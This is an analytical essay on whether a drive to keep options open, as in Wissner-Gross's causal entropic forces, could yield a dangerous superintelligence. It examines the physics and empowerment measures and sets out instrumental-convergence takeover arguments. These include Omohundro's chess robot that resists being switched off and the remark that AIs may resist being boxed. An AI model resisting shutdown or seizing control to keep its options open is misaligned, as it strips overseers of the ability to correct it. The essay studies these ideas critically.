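# Could a drive to keep future options open produce a dangerous superintelligence?

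## What is the claim, and how does it differ from the usual story of a machine turning on its makers?

In 2013 Alex Wissner-Gross, a physicist and computer scientist then at Harvard University, proposed that intelligent behaviour arises from a drive to keep as many futures open as possible. In an io9 interview that year, *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, he suggested that intelligence, and even superintelligence, "may actually emerge from the effort of trying to take control of the world", by which he meant control of all possible futures. (Skynet is the computer network that makes war on humanity in the *Terminator* films.) He suggested that the usual story, in which engineers first build a very intelligent machine that then decides to take over the world, may have the order backwards.

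An older and better-known argument leads to a similar worry. In that argument, almost any machine with an ordinary goal, such as winning at chess, has reason to keep its options open, because options help with nearly any goal. People easily confuse the two arguments, but they rest on different ideas of what intelligence is and fail for different reasons.

### The reversal

Wissner-Gross wanted to overturn what he described to io9 as a long-held assumption that a computer would pass some critical threshold of intelligence and then suddenly turn megalomaniacal. He returned to the point that November in a talk, *A new equation for intelligence* (2013), where he traced the fear back to *R.U.R.*, the play that introduced the word "robot". According to the transcript on Amara, a subtitling site, he said that people may have had "the whole concept of cybernetic revolt in reverse".

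The usual story doesn't explain why a machine that has become clever would also want to rule. Films often give it human ambition or resentment, but a sceptic can fairly reply that nobody has given the machine either. Wissner-Gross's version answers this objection by putting the drive for control first and treating intelligence as the result of that drive working well.

Sceptics still mostly criticise the older story. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, for instance, treats the fear that machines will rise up and take over as a science fiction trope. That may be a fair description of the films, but it does not address the two arguments here, which both try to give a reason for the machine's behaviour.

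Wissner-Gross made a bolder claim to a reporter than in his technical paper. *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), which he wrote with the mathematician Cameron Freer, offers "a first step" toward a link between intelligence and physics and a "potentially general" model of adaptive behaviour. It does not discuss superintelligence or machine takeover. The nearest it comes is a remark that agents of the kind it describes might compete "to consume future histories", as living things compete for food. Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013) quotes him calling the work "a grand unified theory of intelligence". In the same article, Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of Wyoming, expressed some reservations and wanted to understand the mechanism better.

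The inference about world control comes from an interview and a talk, so it did not have to pass peer review at a physics journal. Wissner-Gross has not dropped the underlying idea. In *How to Compress AI Timelines*, from his newsletter The Innermost Loop, he recalls that he and Freer "once proposed" intelligence as a physical force, and he presents the idea alongside current work on AI systems that improve AI systems.

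### The terms

An agent is a system that chooses actions based on what it expects them to cause. A commuter who leaves home early because she expects traffic is an agent. A river that flows around a boulder is not, even if its course looks purposeful, because it doesn't predict anything. This distinction matters because Wissner-Gross sometimes describes intelligence as a force, which suggests something like the river, and sometimes as an effort to seize control, which suggests something like the commuter.

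Suppose the commuter is saving up for a piano because she loves to play. Playing is a final goal, which means she wants it for its own sake. Having the money is an instrumental goal, which means she wants it because it helps with something else.

Her future freedom of action, or her "options", is the range of different futures she can still reach. While the money is in the bank, she can still spend it on a piano, a used car or a few months without work. Once she buys the piano, most of those futures are out of reach. How many options she has also depends on how far ahead she looks. In his talk, Wissner-Gross gave the example of someone travelling through a tunnel, who can go only one way for now but will have many destinations in reach after coming out. A long-term investment works similarly, because the investor gives up ready cash now for more wealth, and so more choice, later.

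A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A pocket calculator has that kind of lead only in arithmetic, while a superintelligence would also have it in proving theorems, running a company, writing software and persuading people. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* uses the word in much the same sense when reporting a warning from Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that such systems are on their way.

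### Two claims about options

The commuter keeps her options open as a means to an end. Once she has enough money for the piano, she will buy it and give up her other options without regret. A hoarder who values open options for their own sake would never buy anything, because every purchase would rule out some other purchase.

Wissner-Gross's claim, which we can call the identity claim, is that all intelligence is, or arises from, a drive to keep options open. On this view, ordinary goals are secondary, and an agent may accept fewer options while pursuing a goal because reaching it will give the agent more. He told Inside Science that his software, unlike nearly all other AI, "does not require the explicit specification of a goal".

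The instrumental claim is that agents with almost any goal have reason to keep options open as a means to that goal, whatever their intelligence consists in. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this claim in print before the 2013 interview. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) described "drives" that would appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. His example in the accompanying talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), was a chess-playing robot that resists being turned off because it could no longer play chess. The philosopher Nick Bostrom then gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which argues that agents with very different final goals will share some instrumental goals. Both men wrote more about survival, resources and self-improvement than about options as such, but these are closely connected, because an agent that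 survives and has resources can do more things than one without them.

This means that specialists had already moved somewhat beyond what Wissner-Gross called "the conventional storyline". The goal of Omohundro's robot is always to play chess. The trouble arises because staying switched on would help it do that, not because it turns megalomaniacal at some threshold.

The two claims also conflict. Bostrom takes intelligence to be, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. In what he calls the orthogonality thesis, he argues that more or less any level of this skill could go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligent machine could care about nothing except counting the grains of sand on Boracay. If the identity claim is right, such a machine is either impossible or hard to explain, because a defender of the claim would have to show how a lifetime of counting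 sand keeps futures open. Perhaps someone could construct a case where it does, but as a general account this looks strained.

Wissner-Gross's own examples sometimes mix the two claims. He told io9 that the best programs for the board game Go choose the move that "preserves the greatest fraction of possible wins". But the goal of such a program is to win, and it doesn't try to preserve the many futures in which it loses. The example therefore supports the instrumental claim fairly well, but the identity claim much less.

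Which claim is right affects what engineers could do to make such a system safe. If intelligence is the seeking of options, engineers could not remove the drive without removing the intelligence, and any confinement would interfere with what makes the system useful. Wissner-Gross drew this conclusion himself when he told io9 that AIs may be "fundamentally antithetical to being boxed", meaning isolated from the outside world. If the drive is only a means to other ends, there is more hope of designing against it. Omohundro defined his drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", though he expected counteracting them to take great care.

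The instrumental claim can also explain part of Wissner-Gross's reversed order. Bostrom points out that becoming more intelligent helps with many goals, and would help enormously if an agent with open-ended goals had a chance of becoming the first superintelligence. So a moderately capable machine that wanted more computing power for some mundane purpose might seize resources first and become superintelligent as a result. The grab for control would then come before the superintelligence and help produce it, but intelligence would not itself consist of seeking control. Readers who find the reversal plausible may have this version in mind rather than Wissner-Gross's, and it needs no new theory of intelligence.

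### Five steps from options to catastrophe

Neither claim by itself implies that anything terrible will happen. An argument that a drive to keep options open would produce a dangerous superintelligence requires five steps.

1. Seeking options can produce behaviour that looks intelligent. This is the step that Wissner-Gross and Freer address directly, with simulations in which simple objects under a push toward more possible futures balance a pole or use a tool.

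2. Intelligence in general consists in seeking options, or requires it. This is the identity claim, and it goes a long way beyond step 1. Flapping wings can produce flight, but aeroplanes do not flap. The instrumental claim can stand in here as a weaker substitute: whatever intelligence turns out to be, intelligent agents with goals will have reason to seek options. Someone who takes the substitute hardly needs step 1.

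3. Systems acquire the drive without anyone designing them to have it. Wissner-Gross and Freer put the push into their simulations by hand, so the results bear on what such a drive does and leave open where it might come from. For real AI systems Wissner-Gross offered io9 only a conjecture, that a machine which repeatedly rewrites itself might settle into seeking more and more options.

4. The drive is strong enough to make systems seek control over people. In the interview the talk slides from keeping futures open to taking control of the world as if these were one activity. They are not. The commuter with money in the bank has plenty of options and rules nobody. An agent that wants more options can learn a skill, make a friend or move somewhere with more going on. To reach control over people, the argument has to show that people stand in the agent's way, or hold something it needs, and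 that its other routes are worse.

5. The result is catastrophic. A system might seek control and fail, or people might stop it early. It might also gain a good deal of control and do little harm. When io9 asked how friendly a superintelligence of his kind would be, Wissner-Gross said that "we don't yet have a universal answer", and he added that cooperation would emerge wherever it opened more futures than competition did. Bostrom later went much further. As the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow recounts in *Instrumental Convergence?*, Bostrom contended in 2014 that instrumental convergence gives reason to expect existential catastrophe as the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

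Someone who gave each of the five steps an 80 per cent chance, granting all the earlier ones, would give the whole chain about a one in three chance, because the probabilities multiply. The numbers are made up, and the steps are certainly not equally doubtful, but the exercise shows why even a striking success at step 1 does not establish the rest. Someone who rejects the identity claim at step 2 outright still has to answer the instrumental claim and steps 3 to 5.

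### Intelligence as something that happens over time

Wissner-Gross has also tried to change what the second step is about. In his short Edge essay *Intelligence As a Property*, he asks scientists to treat intelligence as a process rather than a static property that a system has at a given moment, like a stone's weight. In his account, upright walking, tool use and social cooperation are side effects of a deeper process that tries to maximise future freedom of action, and such a process exists only over an extended period.

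If he is right, we can't ask how intelligent a machine is separately from what goals it has, as people usually do. On the process view, calling a machine intelligent already describes what it tends to do. The critical threshold in the usual story also disappears, because a machine would not become fully intelligent first and acquire an ambition later. A single test score would reveal rather little, so an observer would have to watch what the system does over days or months to see whether its range of possible futures tends to widen.

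However, the essay risks making its claim true by definition. If "intelligence" means the process that maximises future freedom of action, every intelligence seeks options, but we learn nothing about the machines that people ordinarily call intelligent. One of those machines might prove hard theorems without seeking options at all. Learning and planning both take time, so it is easy to grant that intelligence is a process of some kind. Showing that it is this particular process requires evidence from people and machines whose intelligence is clear on other grounds. A woman who gives up a promising career to look after her father closes off many futures, but people would not usually consider her less intelligent for doing so.

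## How can a push toward more possible futures produce behaviour that looks intelligent?

Wissner-Gross's evidence that seeking options can produce intelligent-looking behaviour comes from four computer simulations in his 2013 paper with Freer. In each one, a program calculated which direction of movement would give a simple object, such as a disc or a cart, a wider variety of futures, and pushed it that way.

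To judge the simulations, a reader needs to know what "a wider variety of futures" means and how the program turned that variety into a push. A surprising amount depends on details such as what happens when an imagined path hits a wall.

### From a rubber band to a bundle of futures

The idea starts from a kind of force that physicists have long known. A stretched rubber band contains long chain molecules. Such a chain can crumple in an enormous number of ways but can lie nearly straight in only a few. Heat jiggles it from one arrangement to another at random, so it nearly always ends up crumpled, and whoever is holding the ends feels a pull. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements fit the same large-scale description, which here is the length of the band. Physicists call a pull of this kind an entropic force and write it as

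$$F(X_0) = T\,\nabla_X S(X)\Big|_{X_0}$$

Here $X$ is the large-scale description, $X_0$ is its present value, $S$ is the entropy and $T$ is the temperature. The gradient, $\nabla$, gives the direction in which entropy rises most steeply and how steep that rise is. So the force points toward descriptions that fit more arrangements, and it gets stronger as the temperature rises.

A rubber band has no foresight, because its pull depends only on the arrangements open to its molecules now. Wissner-Gross and Freer replaced arrangements with paths. A path is a complete history of what the system does from now until a later time $\tau$, which is the planning horizon. They put all the paths that start from the same present state into one group and asked how varied the group is. They call the answer causal path entropy:

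$$S_c(X,\tau) = -k_B \int \Pr\big(x(t)\,|\,x(0)\big)\,\ln \Pr\big(x(t)\,|\,x(0)\big)\,\mathcal{D}x(t)$$

The term $\Pr(x(t)\,|\,x(0))$ is the probability that the system follows the path $x(t)$, given that it starts at $x(0)$. The integral adds up the contributions of all possible paths, and $k_B$, Boltzmann's constant, only sets the units. If there are $N$ equally likely paths, the causal path entropy is $k_B$ times the natural logarithm of $N$. A state with a thousand equally likely futures therefore has more causal path entropy than a state with ten. If a state has a thousand possible futures but one of them is almost certain, its entropy is close to zero.

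Because each group of paths belongs to one present state, the entropy has a value at every state that the system could be in now, and so it has a gradient too. This allowed the two researchers to define a force that acts on the system directly, the causal entropic force:

$$F(X_0,\tau) = T_c\,\nabla_X S_c(X,\tau)\Big|_{X_0}$$

*Entropically Driven Agents* (Andrecut, 2025) describes an agent that follows this rule by estimating the entropy at its current position and then moving up the gradient.

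The force has two free parameters. The causal path temperature, $T_c$, sets how strong the force is. Despite its name, it is not something a thermometer could measure, and in a simulation the programmer chooses its value. The horizon, $\tau$, sets how far into the future the paths run.

Wissner-Gross and Freer also list three limits in which the force vanishes. The first is when the dynamics are the same everywhere, as for a walker on an endless featureless plain, because no spot offers more futures than another. The second is when the horizon shrinks to zero. The third is when the system and its surroundings are fully deterministic, because every state then has exactly one future.

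The deterministic case is easy to pass over, but it matters a lot. The variety that the formula measures comes from chance, whereas ordinary talk of keeping options open is about what somebody could choose. A man adrift in a storm has very varied futures, since the waves might carry him to any of a dozen shores, but he can't pick one. Causal path entropy would rate his position highly. (Empowerment, another measure of options, counts only the differences that an agent's own actions can make to what it later observes.)

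### How the program works out the push

In the simulations the chance came from an imaginary heat bath, which gave the objects small random kicks at short intervals. For this set-up Wissner-Gross and Freer derived a working version of the force:

$$F_j = -\frac{2T_c}{T_r}\int f_j(0)\,\Pr\big(x(t)\,|\,x(0)\big)\,\ln\Pr\big(x(t)\,|\,x(0)\big)\,\mathcal{D}x(t)$$

Here $T_r$ is the temperature of the heat bath and $f_j(0)$ is the random kick at the start of a path. The label $j$ identifies the movement being pushed, such as the cart's motion along its track.

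The program simulates many possible futures, each beginning with a kick in some direction. It averages the directions of these kicks, giving more weight to those that lead to more diverse long-term paths, and pushes the object in the resulting direction. The measure of diversity includes the movements of every object in the scene, not only the one being pushed, so knocking a stuck object loose counts as a gain in itself.

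All of the foresight comes from the software's predictions, not from the disc or the cart. As Inside Science reported, the researchers gave this software, Entropica, models of the situations it would face, and the proposal requires a system to predict future histories very quickly. A creature outside a computer would first have to learn how poles and strings behave. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that agents might sample futures from "learned models of their world", but they do not report a simulation in which anything had to learn.

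### The four simulations

In the simplest simulation, the force pushed a particle toward the centre of a two-dimensional box. The centre is farthest from the walls, so random jostling can carry the particle along the greatest variety of paths from there. Ordinary diffusion would not have the same effect, because a diffusing particle's most likely position stays where it started, even though its average position moves slowly toward the centre.

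In the next simulation, a pole hung down from a cart, and the force acted only on the cart. The cart swung the pole up and kept it balanced, as a person balances a broom on an open palm. Wissner-Gross and Freer explain that the cart can easily move an upright pole to any other angle, while a hanging pole takes a lot of energy to shift. A pole that kept spinning would also pass through every angle, but it would turn mostly one way, which limits the variety of angular momenta (roughly, speeds and directions of spin) it can reach. The balanced pole's wobble reminded the researchers of the way people sway when they stand still.

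The tool puzzle imitated experiments with chimpanzees and crows. A large disc stood for the animal. One small disc lay loose, and another sat inside a tube too narrow for the large disc to enter. Under the force, the large disc bumped the loose disc into the tube, where it knocked the other one free. The large disc could then push the freed disc around.

The cooperation puzzle was based on tests in which two chimpanzees, rooks or elephants must pull both ends of a rope together to get something out of reach. In the puzzle, two discs sat in separate compartments, each with a handle to push and each driven by a separate force. A string joined the handles and ran around a bar that carried a third disc. Because the two discs started at uneven positions, they had to coordinate when they began to push, or the string would have slid away from one of them. They first lined up, then pushed down together,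 which pulled the third disc to where both could hit it.

The interesting behaviour appeared in all four systems when two conditions held. First, the energy of the forcing, $k_B T_c$, was larger than the typical energy of the system's own motion. For the pole, that typical energy is the energy needed to lift it from hanging, so the force has to be strong enough to overpower gravity. Second, the horizon was longer than the typical time of the system's own motion. For the pole, that typical time is how long it would take to swing through a half circle under gravity. A program that looks ahead for less time than this can hardly discover that upright is a good position.

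As far as the researchers knew, no simple physical process had passed such animal tests before. But they built small closed worlds in which the clever act was almost the only thing that could add much variety. The tool-use world contained little besides a large disc, a loose disc, a stuck disc and a tube. In the cooperation puzzle, they chose the masses and the drag so that synchronised pulling would move the third disc much more strongly than pulling alone. A crow in a wood has thousands of ways to make its future more varied, such as scattering leaves, and most of them are useless to it. The four simulations give no evidence that the same force would lead the crow to use a tool.

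### A force that exists only in software

The researchers wrote the causal entropic force into their simulations, and nobody has observed one in nature. Outside the simulation, a pole hanging from a cart does not swing upright by itself. Physics Today's *simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence* (2013) reported that they had "proposed the existence of a force", which could lead readers to expect a laboratory to detect it.

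The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis complained in the *New Yorker* that the physics was made up. The science writer Philip Ball disagreed on this point in his blog post *Stuck in the middle again* (2013), where he argued that physicists have long and usefully asked what would happen if a system followed one rule rather than another. They often do this in cosmology and string theory, and it helps them find out which features of a phenomenon are essential.

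Ball also thought there were good reasons to ask this particular "what if". In the quantum theory of light, physicists work out how a photon travels by summing over all the paths it could take. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, among others, had used maximum entropy production as a criterion for how systems out of equilibrium behave, although only for entropy produced in the present, not the future.

Ball found the paper sober and thought it contained little about real intelligence, but he thought a video for Wissner-Gross's start-up, also called Entropica, went "rather over the top". The video included a claim that the software could earn money trading stocks without being told to. Ball wondered whether it had actually made any money or had only performed well enough in a simple simulated market.

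Ball seems right that physicists can learn something real from an imaginary force. But such a thought experiment is useful only when the behaviour follows from the assumed rule, and there is a serious argument that in this case it does not.

### Five cells in a row

A small example shows the problem. A walker starts in one of five cells in a row and takes two steps, tossing a coin before each to decide whether to go left or right.

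Suppose the row runs along the top of a high wall, so that a walker who steps off either end falls, and that path no longer counts. Each cell has four possible two-step paths, and the numbers that remain, going along the row, are 2, 3, 4, 3 and 2. A push toward more paths therefore moves the walker to the middle, as in the simulation of the particle in the box.

Suppose instead that there is a barrier at each end, and a walker who tries to step past it stays put for that turn. From the cell at the left end, the walker now has four equally likely paths: stay twice, stay and then go right, go right and come back, or go right twice. Every other cell also has four paths, so the push disappears, even though the middle is still the farthest cell from both ends. Looking ten steps ahead doesn't restore the push, because every cell then has 1,024 paths.

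### Kappen's objection

Hilbert Kappen, a neurophysicist at Radboud University Nijmegen, argues in a note, *Comment* (2013), that the published simulations resemble the row with barriers. If he is right, the formula gives no force in the cases where Wissner-Gross and Freer reported intelligent behaviour.

He first treats time as a series of small steps. If each step depends only on the present state, the entropy of a whole path is the sum of the entropies of its steps. Each step has a predictable part, which comes from gravity, momentum and so on, and a random kick. The predictable part changes where the system is likely to land, but only the kick scatters it. Kappen gives the entropy of a step as

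$$s_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi \det \nu + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $\nu$ describes the size of the kicks. If the kicks are equally large on average wherever the system is, which Kappen calls state-independent noise, then $s_t$ is the same everywhere. The causal path entropy is then the same for every starting state, its gradient is zero, and there is no force. According to Kappen, all of the reported examples have noise of this kind. If so, there is a fourth limit in which the force vanishes, and it covers every case in the paper.

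The formula measures the variety of whole paths, and a path is in effect a record of the kicks that produced it. The possible sequences of kicks are just as varied when the pole hangs down as when it stands upright, so by this measure the upright pole's futures are no more varied. This is surprising, because an upright pole magnifies a tiny kick into a large swing, while a hanging pole soon settles down again.

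If the kicks do vary in size from place to place, the same formulas give a force that pushes the system toward places where the kicks are larger. A tightrope walker under such a force would move toward stronger gusts, and it would be strange to call that intelligence.

Kappen considers several ways the force might survive. One is to let time run continuously instead of in steps. The path entropy then becomes infinite, but a physicist could instead use relative entropy, which measures how much the system's paths differ from those of a reference motion. Kappen agrees that this quantity depends on the starting state and might supply the reported force. But its value also depends on the reference motion, and Wissner-Gross and Freer did not specify one.

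The walls might instead absorb whatever touches them, like the drop at each end of the first row of cells, so that states near a wall have fewer futures. An agent built this way could still behave sensibly, since it would avoid dead ends. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) describes a later theory whose agents avoid terminal states for a similar reason. But in Kappen's view, the clever behaviour would then come entirely from the interaction with the walls. He also notes that Wissner-Gross and Freer describe their collisions as elastic, meaning that objects bounce off without losing energy. He treats a bounce as the mirror image of the path that would have gone through the wall, so no paths disappear.

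Wissner-Gross and Freer give zero probability to paths that leave the allowed region in deriving their working formula. This could describe either an absorbing wall or a wall that nothing can get through. Their software may also have discarded imagined paths at the walls while letting the simulated objects bounce.

Kappen's proof also fails if the observer sees only part of the system. His sum over steps requires an observer who tracks all of it, because otherwise what is visible next doesn't depend only on what is visible now. Kappen thinks this may explain the tool puzzle and the cooperation puzzle, but not the particle in the box or the pole. He adds that the 2013 paper never mentions partial observation as a requirement.

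The row of cells suggests that partial observation can bring the push back, but that its direction then depends on what the observer sees. Suppose the barriers remain, but the observer sees only whether the walker is in an end cell. The four paths from an end cell still look different from one another. The four paths from the middle look like only two, because the observer can't tell left from right and sees either an arrival at some end or no arrival. The push therefore returns, but it now points toward the ends of the row.

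### Why the objects might have moved anyway

The simulated objects did move as reported, so if Kappen is right, something other than the formula as written must have caused the movement. One possible cause is a shortcut in the calculation. A computer can't list every path, so programmers estimate the diversity of paths from a sample, and a convenient way to do this is to measure how widely the sampled paths spread out.

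Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza (2017) took such a shortcut in *Intelligence of agents produces a structural phase transition in collective behaviour*. They applied a causal entropic force to as many as 800 simulated agents at once, and replaced the probability of each sampled path with a measure of how far the path's positions lie from their average.

Spread and entropy can give different results. In the row with barriers, the path entropy is the same everywhere, but two-step walks from the middle end up farther apart than those from an end cell, so a push toward greater spread leads back to the middle. The table compares the four versions of the example and shows only three cells because the row is symmetrical.

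| Rule and measure | End cell | Next cell | Middle cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping off loses the path: number of surviving paths | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Barrier at each end: number of paths | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Barrier, observer sees only whether the walker is in an end cell: entropy in bits | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Barrier: spread of final positions (variance) | 0.69 | 1.19 | 2 |

The same reasoning would favour an upright pole over a hanging one, because small kicks can send an upright pole to very different places. It is only a guess that the 2013 software contained such a shortcut, but if it did, both the simulations and Kappen's algebra could be right. The software would have been steering the objects toward widely scattered futures, which would still support the modest claim that some kind of push toward varied futures can produce clever-looking behaviour. But it would count against the more ambitious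 claim that the behaviour follows from a general law about entropy, since the law as written would not be what produced it.

Hornischer and colleagues' version did produce orderly behaviour. When the agents' imagined paths reached less than one body width, the agents stayed scattered at random. As the reach grew to about eleven body widths, the agents formed short chains, then a labyrinth, and then a pattern of cells. The researchers connect this orderly behaviour with the agents' "cognitive competence".

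However, order of this sort can arise without any foresight. Andrecut simulated agents that step at random into empty neighbouring squares of a grid and pause while touching at least two others. These agents cannot look ahead, yet they gathered into long chains. The chains joined one side of the grid to the other once about 46 per cent of the squares were full, compared with about 59 per cent for agents placed at random and left in place. So an orderly or purposeful-looking result is weak evidence that the system was seeking options, and an observer would have to check the mechanism.

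### Replies and replications

Wissner-Gross and Freer do not appear to have published a reply to Kappen, and no one appears to have published an independent replication of all four simulations. Later researchers have tended to build on the simulations rather than repeat them. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014), for instance, takes the reported tool use and cooperation as given and extends the principle to groups.

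Programmers have informally tried to reproduce the particle-in-a-box result, with mixed success. The software catalogue Ecosyste.ms lists one program that, according to its programmer, "cannot reproduce the experiment reliably". The programmer attributes this to an error in the code that sends the particle the wrong way, so the failure is weak evidence against the original result. The personal web page *Notes On Entropic Forcing* describes another program, in which the particle did settle near the centre. But that program uses the density of the imagined paths' end points rather than the probabilities of whole paths, so its success fits the shortcut explanation at least as well as the published formula.

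Enrique Canessa, a physicist at the International Centre for Theoretical Physics in Trieste, makes a separate complaint about credit. In *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, he compares the paper's main equations with those of his own 2004 model and argues that he had already published the main relations in a simpler form. The equations look alike, but Canessa assigns probabilities to the states a system can be in, while Wissner-Gross and Freer assign them to whole future paths, and this look-ahead makes the behaviour interesting. His comment does not address whether the simulations support Wissner-Gross and Freer's claims about them.

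A fairly easy experiment could answer much of that question. It would simulate the particle in the box using the exact probabilities of whole paths, once with walls that absorb the imagined paths and once with walls that bounce them back. If Kappen is right, the particle will head for the centre when the walls absorb the paths and only jitter about when the walls bounce them back.

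## How else can options be measured, and what do agents that maximise them do?

Causal path entropy gives a high score to the man adrift in a storm, although the waves alone determine where he goes. In 2005, eight years before Wissner-Gross and Freer's paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, introduced a measure without this defect. The measure, called empowerment, leaves out any variety that the agent's own actions do not control.

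They had noticed that money, high rank in a group of chimpanzees and a large choice of moves in the board game Othello all seem worth having because they let whoever has them do more things. Their advice to an agent that doesn't know what to do was "everything else being equal, keep your options open".

### Empowerment as a message to oneself

The mathematics comes from the theory of communication. An engineer who wants to know how good a telegraph line is can ask how much information a sender could get through it. Klyubin and colleagues treated the world as a line of this kind. An agent's actions are the message that goes in, and its later observation is the message that comes out. Empowerment is the capacity of the line:

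$$\mathcal{E}_n = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,O_n)$$

Here $A_1,\dots,A_n$ are the agent's next $n$ actions and $O_n$ is what it observes after the last of them, so $n$ is the planning horizon. The mutual information, $I$, is the average number of bits of information that the observation provides about the actions. The distribution $p(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ describes how often the agent picks each action sequence, such as all equally often, and the maximum is the largest mutual information that any such distribution achieves. An agent that can reliably bring about any one of $N$ outcomes has $\log_2 N$ bits of empowerment, so two outcomes give one bit.

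The formula takes a maximum, so it measures what an agent could do, not what it does. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, explains that the agent only calculates how it could affect the world. A woman with a full tank of petrol can reach many places, even if she spends the weekend at home.

Suppose an agent lives on a grid with walls around the outside and always sees which cell it is in. It can move in any of four directions or stay put, and if it walks into a wall, it stays where it is. Nothing happens by chance, so its empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells it can reach.

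| Starting cell | Cells in reach, one step | Empowerment, one step | Cells in reach, two steps | Empowerment, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Beside one wall | 4 | 2.00 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |

From open floor, the 25 possible sequences of two actions lead to only 13 different cells. Going left and then right, for example, ends in the same place as staying put twice.

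Since empowerment counts destinations and not routes, it escapes Kappen's objection to causal path entropy. Take the row of five cells with a barrier at each end, and let the walker choose whether to go left, go right or stay put. Every cell has nine possible sequences of two choices, so counting sequences gives no reason to move. But the walker can reach only three cells from an end, four from the next cell and all five from the middle, so an agent seeking empowerment heads for the middle. (The choice to stay put matters here. A walker that had to go left or right each time could reach exactly three cells from anywhere in the row, and empowerment would give no reason to move either.)

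### Variety is not control

Now suppose part of the grid is so slippery that an agent there slides at random whatever it does, and is equally likely to end up in its own cell or any of the four around it. The entropy of its path is the highest possible with five outcomes per step, 2.32 bits for one step and 4.64 bits for two. But its empowerment is zero, because what it observes doesn't depend on what it did.

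The mutual information in the formula is a difference between two entropies:

$$I(A;O) = H(O) - H(O\,|\,A)$$

$H(O)$ measures how varied the outcomes are, and $H(O\,|\,A)$ measures how much of that variety remains once the agent has chosen its action. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, therefore describes empowerment as a combination of variety and controllability. The next table applies the formula to a single step from an open cell. In the middle row, the agent's action works half the time, and the agent slides at random the other half.

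| How often the action works | Variety of outcomes | Variety left after the agent chooses | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 2.32 bits | 0 | 2.32 bits |
| Half the time | 2.32 bits | 1.77 bits | 0.55 bits |
| Never | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits | 0 |

If the agent chose each action equally often, an observer who recorded only where it ended up could not tell the three rows apart. An agent whose actions work half the time has less than a quarter of the empowerment of one whose actions always work.

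"Keeping futures open" can mean seeking varied futures or seeking control, and the two can lead to opposite behaviour. A machine that wanted variety might walk onto the slippery floor, while one that wanted control would stay off it. Wissner-Gross's formula measures variety, so it doesn't by itself support his remark about trying to take control of the world.

The two ideas are mathematically connected. Kiefer cites a result that a generalised form of empowerment, in which the agent acts only at the first moment, corresponds to a version of causal entropic forcing in which the agent controls the initial kick. In the 2013 simulations, that kick was random.

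### Control over what?

Empowerment depends on what an agent can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on an unbounded grid and calculated empowerment five steps ahead. Without a box, the agent can reach 61 cells, which gives 5.93 bits. A box it can't move blocks some routes and lowers empowerment nearby to as little as 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box and see where it goes, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 221 distinguishable combinations of agent and box positions. But if the agent can push the box without seeing it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as without a box.

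*Empowerment*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv from the same year, gives the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any result, this control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. The paper also accepts that the measure does not depend on whether control is useful. An animal in total darkness gains nothing from eyes, but if it can produce a flash that its eyes detect, keeping both the eyes and the flash gives it more empowerment, even if the flash serves no purpose.

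The number of bits of empowerment a choice gives is a poor measure of how much it matters. A dial with 1,024 settings gives its owner ten bits, while a lever that decides whether a village floods gives its owner one bit. An agent that maximised empowerment would prefer the dial. A programmer can change what such an agent pursues by changing which observations go into the calculation.

### Empowered agents at work

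Empowered agents are usually built to calculate the empowerment of each state they could enter next and move to the highest. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) studied a cart and pole guided only by empowerment, with no instruction to keep the pole up, five years before Wissner-Gross and Freer published their cart and pole. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) confirmed with another cart that upright is the state with the highest empowerment. A small push to an upright pole makes a large and predictable difference to where the pole goes. The claim that seeking options can produce clever-looking behaviour therefore doesn't depend on the disputed physics of Wissner-Gross and Freer's 2013 paper.

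*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) describes experiments with an agent in a three-dimensional world of blocks, loosely modelled on the computer game Minecraft. The agent had twelve actions, such as moving, picking up a block and putting one down. Before each move, the program simulated each action, then 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions from the result. It chose the action that left the largest number of different locations within reach.

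The researchers placed three kinds of agent in identical worlds, three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, and let each take 1,000 actions. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug into the ground and used the blocks to build something like a staircase to the upper levels. A flying agent, for which blocks were only obstacles, dug out the middle of the world and destroyed the blocks it removed. An agent that could neither climb nor fly usually stayed where it was, because it could not have got back out of a hole. Its calculation still counted the places it could reach by digging, although it never went to any of them.

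In a second experiment, a stream of lava that killed anything next to it cut the agent off from most of its world. The agent usually took a block from a safe distance, placed it over the stream and crossed. Nobody had told it to cross or to avoid dying. It avoided death because a dead agent's actions have no effect, so its empowerment is zero. In a third experiment, lava spread from one corner. Different runs from the same starting position ended with the agent on an island, in underground tunnels, or behind a dam and trench.

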